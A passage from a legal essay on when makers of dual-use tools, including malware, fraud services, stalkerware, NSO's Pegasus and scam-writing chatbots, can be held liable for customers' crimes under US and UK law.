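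Her case is better if employees have confirmed that a particular account is running a romance scam and left it open. The company would say that it merely failed to cut off a customer. She could reply that it acted by continuing to write letters for a man it knew was a swindler. Her argument seems stronger because the software writes the lies, though *Taamneh* doesn't settle the point.

### Mexico's suit against the gun makers

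The Court applied the same reasoning to physical goods on 5 June 2025, in *Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos*. Mexico had sued seven American gun manufacturers and a distributor over guns that traffickers carry across the border to drug cartels. A 2005 statute, the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act, shields gun companies from most suits over crimes that others commit with their products. It makes an exception for a company that knowingly breaks a law on selling or marketing guns, if the violation caused the harm. As Celis (2025) explains, Mexico argued that the companies had aided and abetted unlawful sales, not that they had made such sales themselves.

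Mexico made three main allegations. The manufacturers supplied dealers they knew were selling to traffickers. They refused to impose controls on those dealers, such as a ban on bulk sales. They also designed and marketed guns to appeal to the cartels, including military-style rifles, pistols decorated with Mexican themes and guns with serial numbers that criminals could easily remove.

Just Security's *SCOTUS Rules for Gun Manufacturers in Mexico Suit But Denies Blanket Immunity* reports that the Supreme Court unanimously reversed an appeal court ruling that had let part of the case go ahead. Justice Kagan had little doubt that some dealers were selling to traffickers and that the manufacturers knew it. But Mexico had not identified any particular unlawful sale that the manufacturers had assisted. It accused a whole industry of assisting an unknown number of sales by mostly unnamed dealers,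 and such a broad accusation needs strong support. The manufacturers sold to distributors, who sold to the dealers, and Mexico had not shown that the manufacturers knew which dealers were breaking the law. Their refusal to police the dealers was only an omission. The rifles and decorated pistols were legal products that also appealed to millions of law-abiding people.

A chatbot character that never admits to being a program may appeal to swindlers, but it has other customers too. Under *Smith & Wesson*, its appeal to swindlers would therefore not prove that the company wanted to help them. A developer that sells only to other businesses can also say, as the gun makers did, that it doesn't know which of them serve criminals. That defence is weaker if the businesses reach the model through the developer's own servers and the developer can see what they use it for.

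Software companies, however, have no equivalent of the gun makers' statute. According to *Supreme Court Blocks Mexico's Gun Lawsuit* (Obermeier, Faucette and Nolette, 2025), Mexico had sued for negligence and related torts. The gun companies were immune because Mexico could not prove aiding and abetting, so no court had to decide whether they had been careless. A claimant who fails to prove aiding and abetting against a chatbot company can still argue that it was negligent.

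### NanoCore and the hackers' forum

Taylor Huddleston, a programmer in Arkansas, wrote NanoCore, a $25 program that lets someone remotely control a Windows computer, open its files, record what its user types and turn on its webcam. Companies use similar products to look after employees' computers, but hackers install them secretly. Huddleston went to prison for aiding hackers, although nobody accused him of hacking anyone himself.

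The Daily Beast's *FBI Arrests Hacker Who Hacked No One*, published before Huddleston pleaded guilty, gives his side. He announced NanoCore in January 2013 on HackForums, a site with more than three million registered users and a busy hacking section. He said he had hoped to sell to schools, support firms and parents. He told customers not to use the program for crime, disabled the copies of those he caught doing so, and at one point removed its ability to steal passwords and record keystrokes. Customers complained, and one compared his policy to "selling guns in a warzone" on condition that buyers only shoot at targets. In early 2015 he handed the business side to another forum member but kept developing the program for 60% of every sale. He sold his remaining interest at the end of that year.

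His other product, Net Seal, damaged this defence. It was a licensing system that let software sellers control who could run their programs. One customer was Zachary Shames, a Virginia student who sold Limitless, a program for secretly recording keystrokes. In the indictment, quoted by Krebs on Security (2017), prosecutors alleged that Huddleston had received more than 25,000 payments from Net Seal customers, at least 1,000 of them from Shames. Limitless reached over 3,000 people, who used it to break into more than 16,000 computers. Huddleston said that Net Seal prevented crime by blocking stolen copies. Allison Nixon, a security researcher who studied HackForums, replied that it was part of a payment system, which sellers there valued because PayPal kept closing their accounts.

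Prosecutors charged him with conspiracy and with aiding and abetting computer intrusions. He pleaded guilty to aiding and abetting on 25 July 2017, and on 23 February 2018 a judge sentenced him to 33 months in prison and two years of supervised release. Prosecutors had asked for seven years, according to the Associated Press. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Arkansas Man Sentenced to Prison for Developing and Distributing Prolific Malware* (2018) states that he admitted intending his products "to be used maliciously". It refers to tens of thousands of computers that NanoCore users infected or tried to infect, while the department's *Man Sentenced for Developing and Distributing Prolific Malware* (2018), issued by the local prosecutors, puts the number above 100,000.

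The case's reach is unclear because Huddleston's lawyers described his guilt more mildly than the prosecutors did. In a filing quoted in PCrisk's *Creator of Nanocore RAT Sentenced to 33 Months in Prison*, they accepted that he broke the law by marketing the programs on a site whose users "would likely use the programs for malicious purposes". Selling where misuse is likely is closer to recklessness than to intent. If that were enough for a conviction, many makers of security tools would be at risk. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told The Daily Beast that criminal liability for dual-use technology usually requires fairly clear intent to promote the criminal use. The admission of intent makes Huddleston's conviction much easier to reconcile with that rule.

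The evidence is clearer in a similar case from 2018. Colton Grubbs sold LuminosityLink, another remote-access program, to over 6,000 customers at $39.99 each. Although he called it a tool for system administrators, he admitted in his plea agreement that he knew some customers would use it to break into computers (*United States of America v. Colton Grubbs*, U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Kentucky, 2018). His marketing stressed that buyers could install it without the computer's owner noticing and that it stopped security software from detecting it. He also answered private questions about how to control victims' computers unseen, and organised at least nineteen volunteers to help other customers.

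Grubbs pleaded guilty to conspiracy to break into computers, along with money laundering and hiding evidence, not to aiding and abetting. Still, his conduct shows how a seller can move from supplying a program to taking part in its misuse. He knew what the customers wanted to do, and he and his volunteers helped them do it. A disclaimer on a website counts for very little when the seller also explains in private messages how to avoid detection.

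### iSpoof and the UK Fraud Act

In Britain, prosecutors can charge the supply of a fraud tool as an offence in itself. The best-known recent defendant is Tejay Fletcher, who ran iSpoof, a website that sold monthly subscriptions for disguising where a phone call came from. A subscriber could make a bank's number appear on a victim's phone, pose as a bank employee, and use other iSpoof tools to obtain passwords and PINs.

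The Crown Prosecution Service's *Man jailed for role in running website involved in multi-million-pound fraud* (2023) puts losses at more than £43 million in the UK and at least £100 million worldwide. Users targeted over 200,000 people in the UK. The site's operators earned about £3.2 million in Bitcoin from subscriptions, of which Fletcher received at least £1.3 million. He pleaded guilty on 20 April 2023 to making or supplying articles for use in fraud, encouraging or assisting an offence, and two offences of handling criminal property. A judge at Southwark Crown Court sentenced him the next month to 13 years and four months, on 19 May according to the prosecutors and 18 May according to the police statement reprinted in Parikiaki's *Man jailed for multi-million pound fraud operation after Met-led multi-agency investigation* (2023).

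The charge about articles comes from section 7 of the Fraud Act 2006, which applies in England, Wales and Northern Ireland and carries up to ten years in prison. It is an offence to make, adapt, supply or offer to supply an article in either of two states of mind:

- knowing that the article is designed or adapted for use in the course of fraud or in connection with it; or
- intending someone to use it to commit fraud or to help commit fraud.

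Section 8 makes clear that an article can be a program or electronic data.

Knowledge under section 7 concerns what the article is designed for. The government's explanatory notes to the Act give the example of a device that makes an electricity meter under-record. Its maker knows what the device does, so he can commit the offence without caring whether any particular buyer installs it. Intention concerns how the article will be used, so the section can also cover an innocent article. A man who gives a friend an ordinary printer so that the friend can forge invoices has supplied an article for fraud.

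Neither version requires anyone to commit a fraud, whereas American aiding and abetting requires someone to carry out the main wrong first. A prosecutor in London could charge the seller of a scam program before anyone had bought it, because offering to supply it is enough. American law has a comparable offence for secret listening devices, and prosecutors have used it against stalkerware.

British law is stricter still about hacking tools. Under section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act 1990, it is an offence to supply an article believing that someone is likely to use it for hacking. Huddleston's lawyers came close to admitting that he believed this. Section 7 of the Fraud Act 2006 doesn't include the same test, so a supplier who merely thinks that fraud is likely doesn't commit an offence under that section.

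Fletcher's charge of encouraging or assisting an offence comes from the Serious Crime Act 2007, and one form of it is wider than section 7. A person can commit it by doing something that could help with one or more crimes, believing that it will help and that someone will commit at least one of those crimes, even without knowing which one. Read literally, this might cover the developer of a general chatbot who is certain that a few users are swindlers. But the Act also provides a defence for people who act reasonably, and a developer who provides a useful product and takes sensible precautions would have a good claim to it.

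### Would a scam-writing chatbot qualify?

A chatbot can easily be an "article", since it is a program, and so can the text it writes. The explanatory notes' examples of electronic data covered by section 8 include draft letters for "advance fee" frauds, in which a swindler promises a large payment in return for a smaller one up front. Someone who sells a file of such letters can therefore commit the offence, and there is no obvious reason to treat a program that writes them on demand differently.

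The harder question is the supplier's state of mind. In 2023 sellers on criminal forums and messaging channels began to advertise FraudGPT as a chatbot for writing deceptive emails and building fake websites. A seller who describes a program this way has given prosecutors most of their case under either version of the offence. A company that offers a general chatbot for ordinary work did not design it for fraud and doesn't intend anyone to use it for fraud, and knowing that some people will do so satisfies neither test.

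The persona app from the dating-site scam falls between them. Staying in character has lawful uses, so the app's basic function doesn't show that the company designed it for fraud. But suppose the company adds a button that produces a hospital bill in the character's name, with a working payment link that a novelist wouldn't need. A prosecutor could argue that the company had adapted the app for fraud even if many customers never press the button, because Section 7 doesn't state that fraud must be the article's only purpose.

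The word "adapts" also describes fine-tuning fairly well. Someone who trains a general model on successful scam messages changes an ordinary article into one for use in fraud. The base developer would not share that person's guilt merely because they started with its model.

When a swindler asks for a letter that will persuade a widow to pay a hospital bill, the letter is arguably designed for fraud, and the company's computers have made and supplied it. But the offence requires knowledge or intention, and software has neither in the legal sense, so prosecutors would have to find a person who knew. Since December 2023 an English court has been able to convict a company of fraud offences, including this one, if a senior manager commits them while acting within their authority. If a senior manager learned that an account was running a scam and chose to let the software keep writing its letters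 for the subscription fee, the company could face a serious risk of conviction. It would be much harder to prosecute the company over an automatic reply that nobody saw.

It is also unclear whether offering a hosted chatbot counts as supply, since users never receive the program, only access to it and the text it produces. Fletcher also sold access to a website, and his conviction suggests that prosecutors don't consider this an obstacle. But he pleaded guilty, so no appeal court had to decide the point.

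### The murder manual

Fraudsters work mainly with words, and American companies can argue that the First Amendment protects the words their products supply. The leading precedent against this argument is *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises*, which a federal appeals court decided in November 1997.

Lawrence Horn hired James Perry to kill Horn's former wife, Mildred, and their disabled son, Trevor, so that Horn could inherit the settlement for the boy's injuries. In March 1993 Perry killed both of them and Trevor's nurse, Janice Saunders. He closely followed many of the instructions in *Hit Man*, a manual for contract killers that he had bought from Paladin Press. The victims' families sued the publisher for aiding and abetting the murders.

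Paladin wanted a quick ruling that the First Amendment protected the book whatever its purpose. For the purposes of its motion, it conceded that it had assisted Perry, that it had intended to attract and assist criminals, and that it knew and intended that criminals would use the book to plan and carry out murders for hire. The trial judge ruled for Paladin in 1996, relying on a Supreme Court rule that protects advocacy of crime unless it incites imminent crime. The appeal court reversed, holding that the rule protects abstract advocacy but doesn't give a publisher the right to help a murderer with detailed instructions. The Supreme Court declined to take the case, and Paladin settled in 1999 before a trial.

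The concessions limit the precedent, because no jury had to decide what Paladin intended. Judge Michael Luttig, who wrote the appeal court's opinion, added that even without the concessions a jury could have inferred intent from the book's contents, its marketing and its limited lawful use. But the court did not need this point to decide the appeal, so later judges can give it less weight. Luttig also stressed that a publisher is not ordinarily liable just because it could foresee that a reader would misuse information. He thought the First Amendment might require proof of real intent to help the wrongdoer, to protect people who publish useful but dangerous information.

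No chatbot company is likely to concede intent as Paladin did, so a claimant would have to prove it, and a general chatbot has far more lawful uses than *Hit Man*. The claimant's case might be easier in another respect. A chatbot can answer follow-up questions, correct a plan and adapt a lie to one victim, which is closer to the help an accomplice gives than selling everyone the same book. *Rice* is therefore useful mainly for showing that help given in words can still count as aiding and abetting, and much less useful for working out how to prove that a company intended to help.

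### What separates the two groups

Twitter and the gun makers offered their products to a broad public. Fletcher sold to fraudsters, and Huddleston and Grubbs advertised among people who discussed breaking into computers. Choosing such an audience is strong evidence of intent because the seller had alternatives. It isn't conclusive, because HackForums also had sections on gaming and ordinary programming, and security researchers read criminal forums too. But a mixed audience doesn't protect a seller who means to serve the criminals in it. Paladin insisted that it also sold *Hit Man* to novelists and people who enjoyed reading about crime, and the families' case still survived.

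The convicted suppliers also gave help suited to the crime. iSpoof combined a false caller number with tools for collecting the victim's PIN, and Grubbs explained how to avoid detection. Courts can infer a guilty mind from such help because it usually shows that the supplier knows what the customer is doing.

With conversational software, tailored help no longer implies knowledge, because a chatbot gives such help even to a swindler its owner knows nothing about. *Taamneh* allows strong evidence of either help or knowledge to make up for weak evidence of the other, so a court could decide that a chatbot gave so much help that weak evidence of knowledge is enough. But *Taamneh* still requires conscious participation. The better reading is that a chatbot's tailored help counts heavily against a company only when a person there designed the chatbot to assist the wrong or knew about the customer's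 plan.

Profit is the least reliable way to tell the groups apart, since Twitter and Google earned advertising revenue from ISIS material and gun makers profit from a rifle whoever ends up with it. Fletcher, however, depended on crime, because a caller-disguise service for fraudsters has little income without fraud. Huddleston's position was less clear-cut, but Nixon thought he had a strong financial reason to "play ignorant", because he could not have earned nearly as much on a forum with fewer criminals. A company that would lose most of its customers if it stopped the abuse has a much larger stake in the abuse continuing than a general chatbot company that would lose a tiny fraction of its subscribers.

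The difference in outcomes also reflects what the civil plaintiffs and the prosecutors could prove. The Alassaf family and Mexico lost before discovery, as did Amarin in the heart-drug case. Prosecutors could search Huddleston's house and take his computers, and they relied on group chat logs. Huddleston, Grubbs and Fletcher all then pleaded guilty, so no jury decided whether less evidence would have been enough. Someone who has lost her savings to a scam app can't search the company's offices, and the best evidence for her civil claim may well come from a criminal case against that company.

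## Stalkerware: from StealthGenie to pcTattletale

Stalkerware is consumer software for secretly monitoring another person's phone or computer. A typical customer is a husband who suspects an affair. He takes his wife's phone for a few minutes, unlocks it, installs the app and gives it access to her messages and location. The app hides itself and sends copies of what it collects to the seller's servers. He can then view them on a website without handling her phone again.

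American criminal law treats sellers of stalkerware more strictly than it treats most other toolmakers. The federal Wiretap Act of 1968 punishes people who intercept private communications, and section 2512 also punishes the trade in devices for doing so secretly. Huddleston and Grubbs, who sold remote-access programs, admitted to aiding hackers or conspiring with them. But under section 2512, prosecutors don't need to connect the seller to anyone else's crime, and they can bring a case even if no customer ever used the product. The maximum sentence is five years in prison.

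### What "primarily useful" means

Section 2512 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code covers making, possessing, selling, shipping and advertising. To convict someone of making or selling a device, prosecutors must prove that:

- the defendant intentionally made or sold it;
- its design made it "primarily useful" for secretly intercepting communications;
- the defendant knew this, or had reason to know it; and
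- the defendant also knew or had reason to know that the device or a part of it had crossed or would cross a state or national border.

The last element is easy to prove for an app sold online. Courts have read "interception" narrowly, to mean capturing a message while it is on its way, as the Sixth Circuit explained in *Luis v. Zang* (2016), a suit against a spyware company. Once the message has arrived, it is in storage, and a different part of federal law protects it. An app that only copied old photographs from a phone would therefore probably fall outside section 2512.

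The second element is the most important. The Senate committee that reported on the 1968 Act gave examples such as a microphone disguised as a fountain pen and a transmitter hidden in a martini olive. The committee expected the law to cover a fairly narrow group of devices, but added that some innocent uses would not by themselves exempt a device. An ordinary tape recorder can record a conversation secretly, but no part of its design is meant to keep the recording secret, whereas the fountain pen disguise serves only to hide the microphone.

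The section can also apply to someone who alters a lawful product. In *United States v. Herring* (1993), the federal appeals court in Atlanta applied it to satellite television decoders that the manufacturer had made lawfully but someone else had modified to unscramble channels without payment.

The copyright rule in *Sony* protects products with substantial lawful uses unless there is separate evidence of a bad purpose, as there was in *Grokster*. Under section 2512, the design can be enough without such evidence, and a jury has to decide which use is the main one. A monitoring app with a real but smaller market among parents could pass the *Sony* test and still be illegal to sell.

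The required state of mind is also lower. A seller who has "reason to know" what a product is mainly useful for can be liable without wanting anyone to use it that way. The standard is close to negligence, although the seller must make or sell the product intentionally.

The advertising rules are closer to *Grokster*. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Scope of 18 U.S.C § 2512 Prohibitions* explains that the section bans any advertisement that promotes a device, of whatever kind, for secret interception. A shop can sell baby monitors, but it can't advertise them for secretly listening to a wife's conversations. The ban applies only to published advertisements, whereas in *Grokster* an unreleased draft could help prove intent.

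Phone companies are exempt in the normal course of their business. American federal, state and local governments and their contractors are also exempt, according to the text on FindLaw. The exemption doesn't mention foreign governments, which are the main customers of professional spyware companies such as Israel's NSO Group.

### StealthGenie

The first criminal case over a phone spyware app began in September 2014. Hammad Akbar, a Danish citizen living in Lahore, ran the company that sold StealthGenie for iPhone, Android and BlackBerry phones. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Pakistani Man Indicted for Selling 'StealthGenie' Spyware App*, the indictment alleged that the app recorded calls, let the customer listen to them live, and copied emails, text messages, photographs and the address book. The customer could also allegedly call the phone to turn on its microphone and hear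 any conversation within 15 feet.

Prosecutors charged Akbar with conspiracy and three offences under section 2512: selling a secret interception device, advertising a device he knew to be one, and advertising a device as one. A jury could have convicted him on the last charge even if it had decided that StealthGenie was mainly useful for something else.

The strongest evidence was a business plan that described the target customers as husbands, wives, boyfriends and girlfriends who suspected their partners of cheating "or if they just want to monitor them". The website and its testimonials also focused on people who wanted to monitor someone else's phone. Prosecutors alleged that Akbar and others had invented the testimonials. According to the ABA Journal's *Maker of eavesdropping and surveillance app indicted*, the indictment also alleged that more than 65% of users had probably bought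 the app to watch a romantic partner.

The 65% figure is useful evidence, but it doesn't settle the legal question, because the statutory section concerns what a device's design makes it useful for, not what most buyers do with it. An ordinary voice recorder would have the same design even if 65% of its buyers used it to spy. The percentage matters more when it is consistent with the design and the marketing, as it was here.

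FBI agents arrested Akbar in Los Angeles on 27 September 2014, a day after a judge in Virginia had let the FBI take the website offline. The company rented its servers at a data centre in that state, which gave an American court control over a business run from Pakistan. He pleaded guilty in November. VOA News reports that the court fined him $500,000 and made him hand the app's source code to the government. He served no further time in jail. Bannister (2014), in *Retailer of Mobile Device Spouse-Spyware App Pleads Guilty, Gets Fined $500,000*, adds that he admitted publishing an advertisement in November 2011 and selling the app to an undercover FBI agent in December 2012.

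The government had also brought a civil suit, since the Act allows it to ask a court to stop such products. Judge Leonie Brinkema permanently banned the sale and use of StealthGenie, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Federal Court Shuts Down Spyware Product Permanently*. An order like this can help the people being watched more than a fine can, because it cuts customers off from the phones they are monitoring.

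### pcTattletale

More than eleven years passed before the next conviction of a stalkerware seller. In the meantime, prosecutors used section 2512 against people who brokered more expensive products. In San Diego, Carlos Guerrero signed a plea agreement for conspiring to violate the section (U.S. Department of Justice, *Plea Agreement*), and in 2023 the same prosecutors' office charged Julio Santamaria with a similar conspiracy (U.S. Department of Justice, 2023).

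The San Diego prosecutors next targeted Bryan Fleming, who ran pcTattletale from Michigan. His software made a video of everything that happened on a phone or computer, and the customer watched it on a website. According to The Record's *Stalkerware operator pleads guilty in rare prosecution*, which draws on an agent's search warrant application, the federal agency Homeland Security Investigations began looking at pcTattletale and more than 100 other stalkerware websites in June 2021.

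The agents easily found evidence that Fleming marketed the software for secretly monitoring partners. In a YouTube video, he recommended it to people who doubted a spouse's honesty and told them that once it was on the phone, "they won't be able to see it". In November 2021 an agent called Nick Jones posed as a marketer and offered to promote the software for a commission. Fleming sent him four advertising banners, one of which called the product the "#1 catch a cheater spy app", and told him that more women wanted to catch their men than the other way round.

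A few days later Jones wrote again, this time as a customer who wanted to install the software on her boyfriend's phone. Fleming offered to help. In January 2022 Jones paid $99.99 for a subscription covering three devices, put the app on a test phone and confirmed that he could read its messages and follow its location. The company also sent him a video that described the app as "completely undetectable by the user of the phone".

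In July 2022, agents obtained a warrant for Fleming's emails and found several from customers who wanted help spying on their partners. In one email, from May 2019, a customer worried that a boyfriend would see the purchase on his credit card statement. Fleming replied that the purchase could appear as a "generic computer scan".

The test installation showed what the software did. The banners and video showed how Fleming advertised it, and the emails showed that he knew who his customers were and what they wanted. Fleming told people on his website not to use the product unlawfully, but when a customer wanted to watch a boyfriend, he offered to disguise the charge on the boyfriend's credit card statement, which could only help to keep the boyfriend from finding out. Most claimants would struggle to get such an email, since the agents needed a search warrant to obtain it.

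Fleming pleaded guilty in January 2026 to a single count under section 2512, although some early reports, including Malwarebytes' *pcTattletale founder pleads guilty as US cracks down on stalkerware* (2026) and Cluley's *pcTattletale founder pleads guilty in rare stalkerware prosecution* (2026), listed computer hacking and conspiracy among the charges. CyberScoop's *pcTattleTale stalkerware maker sentence includes fine, supervised release* quotes his plea agreement, in which he admitted advertising directly to people who wanted to spy on spouses or partners without their knowledge.

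On 3 April 2026 a judge sentenced Fleming to the one day he had already served and fined him $5,000, as Smalley reports in *First stalkerware maker prosecuted since 2014 receives no jail time*. CyberScoop adds a period of supervised release. heise online's *Stalkerware sales treated lightly by US court*, which draws on the court file, doesn't mention one, but the accounts are compatible because a judge can combine supervised release with a sentence of time served. Fleming also had to forfeit property connected with the crime.

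The sentencing guidelines had suggested up to six months. heise online points out that no victim sent the court a statement, which may have helped Fleming. People who never discover the software can't describe what it did to them. The number of victims is uncertain. An intruder who broke into the company's systems in 2024 counted 138,000 customers and more than 300 million stored screenshots, while Fleming told the court he had gained only about 1,200 customers a year.

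Fleming's lawyer said his client hadn't known stalkerware was illegal until agents arrested him in December 2022. That was no defence, because section 2512 requires a seller to know, or have reason to know, what the product is mainly useful for, but doesn't require him to know the law. It was also a weak plea for leniency, since Fleming kept the business open after his arrest, until the 2024 break-in.

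Eva Galperin, the director of cybersecurity at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told The Record that the conviction would probably deter American operators. But many other operators are abroad and out of reach. A $5,000 fine, about the price of 50 subscriptions at $99.99 each, may not deter many people.

### The FTC's orders against Retina-X and SpyFone

Between the two convictions, most of the American action against stalkerware came from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law. The FTC can act against unfair business practices without proving intent. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid, and its benefits don't outweigh that injury. People who don't know that an app is on their phones can hardly avoid the injury it causes.

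In October 2019 the FTC announced a settlement with Retina-X Studios and its owner, James Johns. The company had sold more than 15,000 subscriptions to three apps, MobileSpy, PhoneSheriff and TeenShield, which it presented as tools for monitoring employees and children. The FTC alleged that customers had to bypass a phone's security protections to install the apps, that Retina-X explained how to remove the icon, and that the company did nothing to make sure customers had a legitimate purpose. A hacker had also broken into the company's storage twice.

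The settlement allowed Johns to sell monitoring apps only if each customer stated in writing that the app was for monitoring a child, an employee or another adult who had agreed in writing. The phone also had to display an icon with the app's name, which only a parent monitoring a child could remove. The icon is the stronger protection, because a jealous husband who signed a false statement would still have trouble explaining the icon.

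The FTC went further in September 2021 with Support King, the company behind SpyFone, and its chief executive, Scott Zuckerman. It banned both from the surveillance business, the first time it had done so, and ordered them to delete the data they had collected and warn the owners of the phones. Rohit Chopra, then a commissioner, wrote separately that the settlement didn't protect anyone from prosecution and urged criminal authorities to look at the industry. In 2025 Zuckerman asked the FTC to cancel or change the order, arguing that it burdened his other businesses, but the FTC refused in December.

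These orders came from settlements, so no court decided whether selling a hidden monitoring app is unfair in itself. They do show that a regulator can specify how a lawful replacement would have to work, as in the Retina-X order, whereas a criminal court can usually only punish the seller for the old product. New York's attorney general, Letitia James, used a similar remedy in 2023, when she fined the stalkerware seller Patrick Hinchy and his companies $410,000 and required the apps to notify the owners of monitored phones.

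### A suit by the person spied on

Victims of stalkerware can sometimes bring their own lawsuits. In 2009, Javier Luis of Florida met Catherine Zang of Ohio in an online chatroom, and they began writing to each other every day, though they never met in person. Her husband, Joseph, became suspicious and secretly installed a program called WebWatcher on her computer. He later used the messages it captured to get better terms in their divorce.

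Luis sued Joseph Zang and several others, including Awareness Technologies, the maker of WebWatcher, and settled with everyone except Awareness. He had written the complaint without a lawyer, and a trial judge dismissed it because Zang, not Awareness, had installed the program. In August 2016 the Sixth Circuit reversed that decision two to one.

According to the complaint, WebWatcher copied messages as people sent them and immediately forwarded the copies to Awareness's servers in California, where Zang could read them whenever he liked. Awareness argued that this wasn't interception because a customer could read the messages only afterwards. The majority looked at when the program captured a message, not when the customer read it, and Awareness had advertised "near real-time" recording. Fenwick's *Litigation Alert The Sixth Circuit Expands Potential Federal Wiretap Act Liability* notes that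 the program captured and forwarded messages without any further action by the customer. Because WebWatcher worked this way, Awareness could itself have intercepted the messages.

The majority also let Luis sue under section 2512, a more controversial ruling. A separate section of the Wiretap Act lets victims sue anyone who "engaged in" a violation that affected their communications, but earlier courts had refused to apply it to people who merely possessed an interception device. The majority distinguished those cases because Awareness had allegedly made, marketed, sold and operated the device that captured Luis's messages (quoted in Techdirt, *Court Says Man Can Sue Maker Of Web-Monitoring Software*, 2016).

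Judge Alice Batchelder dissented. She doubted that WebWatcher was "primarily useful" for secret interception, since employers and parents can use a monitoring program openly. She also thought that, even if it was, the Act gave victims no right to sue over a breach of section 2512. The full Sixth Circuit declined to rehear the case the following month.

The decision established only that Luis's allegations were good enough for the case to continue. Inside Privacy's *Sixth Circuit Allows Lawsuit to Proceed Against Electronic Monitoring Software Company* warned that the ruling might be an outlier. The reasoning about interception is the more persuasive half, because it treats the company as a participant and not just a supplier. According to the Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog's *Cloud Storage Trips Up Spyware Software Service Under the Wiretap Act*, the company's problem was storing the messages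 on its own servers, not selling the software.

A company that runs a chatbot resembles Awareness in this respect, because its own computers generate every message. A developer that only publishes open weights is more like an ordinary seller. *Luis* concerned the wording of the Wiretap Act, so it doesn't bind a court in a fraud case, but it gives a claimant a useful example of a company that could not put all the blame on its customer.

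### Child trackers and anti-theft apps

Fleming and Akbar openly marketed their software as a way to spy. Most of the apps that abusers can use are harder to classify. Rahul Chatterjee and colleagues (2018) first studied them in detail in *The Spyware Used in Intimate Partner Violence*. They started with the kind of search a suspicious partner might type, collected Google's suggested searches, and followed the results to websites and app stores. They then used machine learning to pick out potentially dangerous apps and checked a sample by hand.

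Researchers found several hundred apps that could be used to spy on a partner. Dozens were overt spyware, but most were dual-use, with a legitimate purpose such as finding a stolen phone or keeping a child safe. An anti-theft app that reports a phone's location works equally well for tracking a girlfriend. The antivirus and anti-spyware programs they tested failed to identify dual-use apps as a threat.

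Some sellers knew about this second market and wanted it. Jennifer Valentino-DeVries of *The New York Times* (2018) described examples from the study and her own reporting in *Hundreds of Apps Can Empower Stalkers to Track Their Victims*. KidGuard, which presented itself as a tool for parents, published an article on how to read deleted texts on a lover's phone. Spyzie bought Google ads that appeared beside searches about catching a cheating girlfriend. The researchers also wrote to the support staff of nine tracking companies, posing as women who wanted to secretly watch their husbands, and only TeenSafe refused to help.

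That last test is a good way to find out what a dual-use seller intends, because the seller's answer to a customer who admits a bad purpose is much better evidence than the wording of a home page. A Homeland Security agent used the same method on Fleming three years later. It would also work on a company that sells persona apps, although a reply from an automated support assistant would be weaker evidence than one from an employee.

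In *The Many Kinds of Creepware Used for Interpersonal Attacks* (2020), Kevin Roundy and colleagues used data from about 50 million Android devices to look for apps that tended to appear on the same phones as known surveillance apps. Besides more spyware, they found apps for harassment, fraud and impersonation, including some that faked the sender of a message. They reported 1,095 apps to Google, which removed 813.

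Google tightened its store's rules in 2020. Monitoring apps must now show a permanent notification, and developers must not present them as tools for secret surveillance. But many hidden apps are available only from their sellers' websites. *No Privacy Among Spies* (Liu et al., 2023) examined 14 leading Android spyware apps and found that they used various techniques to hide and poorly protected the data they took. *Surveillance Disguised as Protection* (Maier, Tanczer and Klausner, 2025) compared 20 parental control apps from Google's store with 20 from elsewhere, and found that eight of the apps from elsewhere matched known signs of stalkerware.

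The market may be shrinking slightly. Galperin told The Record that a survey she worked on with the testing laboratory AV-Comparatives found 17 stalkerware products on sale in 2025, down from 20 in 2021. The difference is too small to attribute to any particular law or prosecution.

### Discreet sellers and software that only deceives

Akbar and Fleming sold apps that hid from the person using the phone, and their advertisements encouraged customers to take advantage of that. Both facts were easy to prove. When a seller markets the same hidden app to worried parents, the advertising no longer provides that evidence, and the hiding becomes more ambiguous because some parents also want to monitor a child secretly. Batchelder's doubts about WebWatcher show that even a judge looking at a company's marketing materials can be unsure what a product is mainly for.

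Prosecutors have mostly left such sellers alone. In October 2014, days after Akbar's arrest, the Electronic Frontier Foundation reported that hundreds of American police agencies had given families ComputerCOP, a child-safety program that could record keystrokes. The title of Techdirt's *Spy(ware) Vs. Spy(ware)* contrasts an indictment for one creator with police praise for another. The comparison isn't quite fair to the police, because a parent who monitors a young child's computer is in a very different position from someone who bugs a partner's phone, though a program made for parents can run on a partner's computer.

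Careful wording does not make a hidden app legal, because Section 2512 covers a product's design however its seller describes it. The lack of prosecutions may reflect limited resources and sellers who live abroad. Still, the investigation that began with more than 100 websites has led to one publicly reported stalkerware conviction, of a man who advertised on YouTube under his own name.

The greater limit for conversational software is the word "interception". The man who poses as an engineer on a dating site doesn't intercept the woman's messages, because she sends them to him and he pastes them into the app after they arrive. A program that writes threats to an ex-partner or forges a report about her doesn't capture anyone's communications either. The United States has no general federal offence of selling software primarily useful for deceiving people. The nearest equivalent is the British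 Fraud Act's ban on supplying articles designed for fraud.

Congress could pass such a law, but the test would be harder to apply. An investigator can check whether stalkerware is designed to be secret by installing the app and seeing whether an icon appears. Deception depends on what the reader believes, so the same love letter can deceive someone on a dating site or serve as dialogue in a novel. A court would have to look for features that are useful only when the reader doesn't know the truth, such as a button that produces a fake hospital bill.

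## Government spyware: WhatsApp v. NSO Group

NSO Group, an Israeli company, sells governments Pegasus, a program that secretly takes over phones. Consumer stalkerware usually has to be installed by someone holding the victim's phone, but a Pegasus customer can often infect a phone in another country without its owner tapping anything. NSO has long said that only its customers operate the program. In an activist's lawsuit in Thailand, NSO told the court that it "does not operate or utilize its products", according to The Record's *Testimony from NSO Group raises questions about its culpability for spyware abuses*. WhatsApp's American lawsuit tested that defence, and NSO lost.

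### The 2019 attack

In May 2019 WhatsApp discovered that someone was using a flaw in its voice-calling feature to put spyware on its users' phones. It quickly fixed the flaw, but the attack had affected about 1,400 devices. The targets included journalists, human rights activists and dissidents (Lubin, 2025, *Unpacking WhatsApp's Legal Triumph Over NSO Group*). WhatsApp and its parent company, now called Meta, sued NSO in California on 29 October 2019.

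The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order re Motions for Summary Judgment, Motion for Sanctions* (2024) explains how the attack worked. NSO built a modified version of WhatsApp's app, which it called the WhatsApp Installation Server. This program contacted a target's phone through WhatsApp's servers and got the phone to send back details of its operating system and memory that an ordinary user can't obtain. It then sent messages that caused the phone to install Pegasus. NSO's customer could then collect the owner's messages and location and turn on the microphone and camera.

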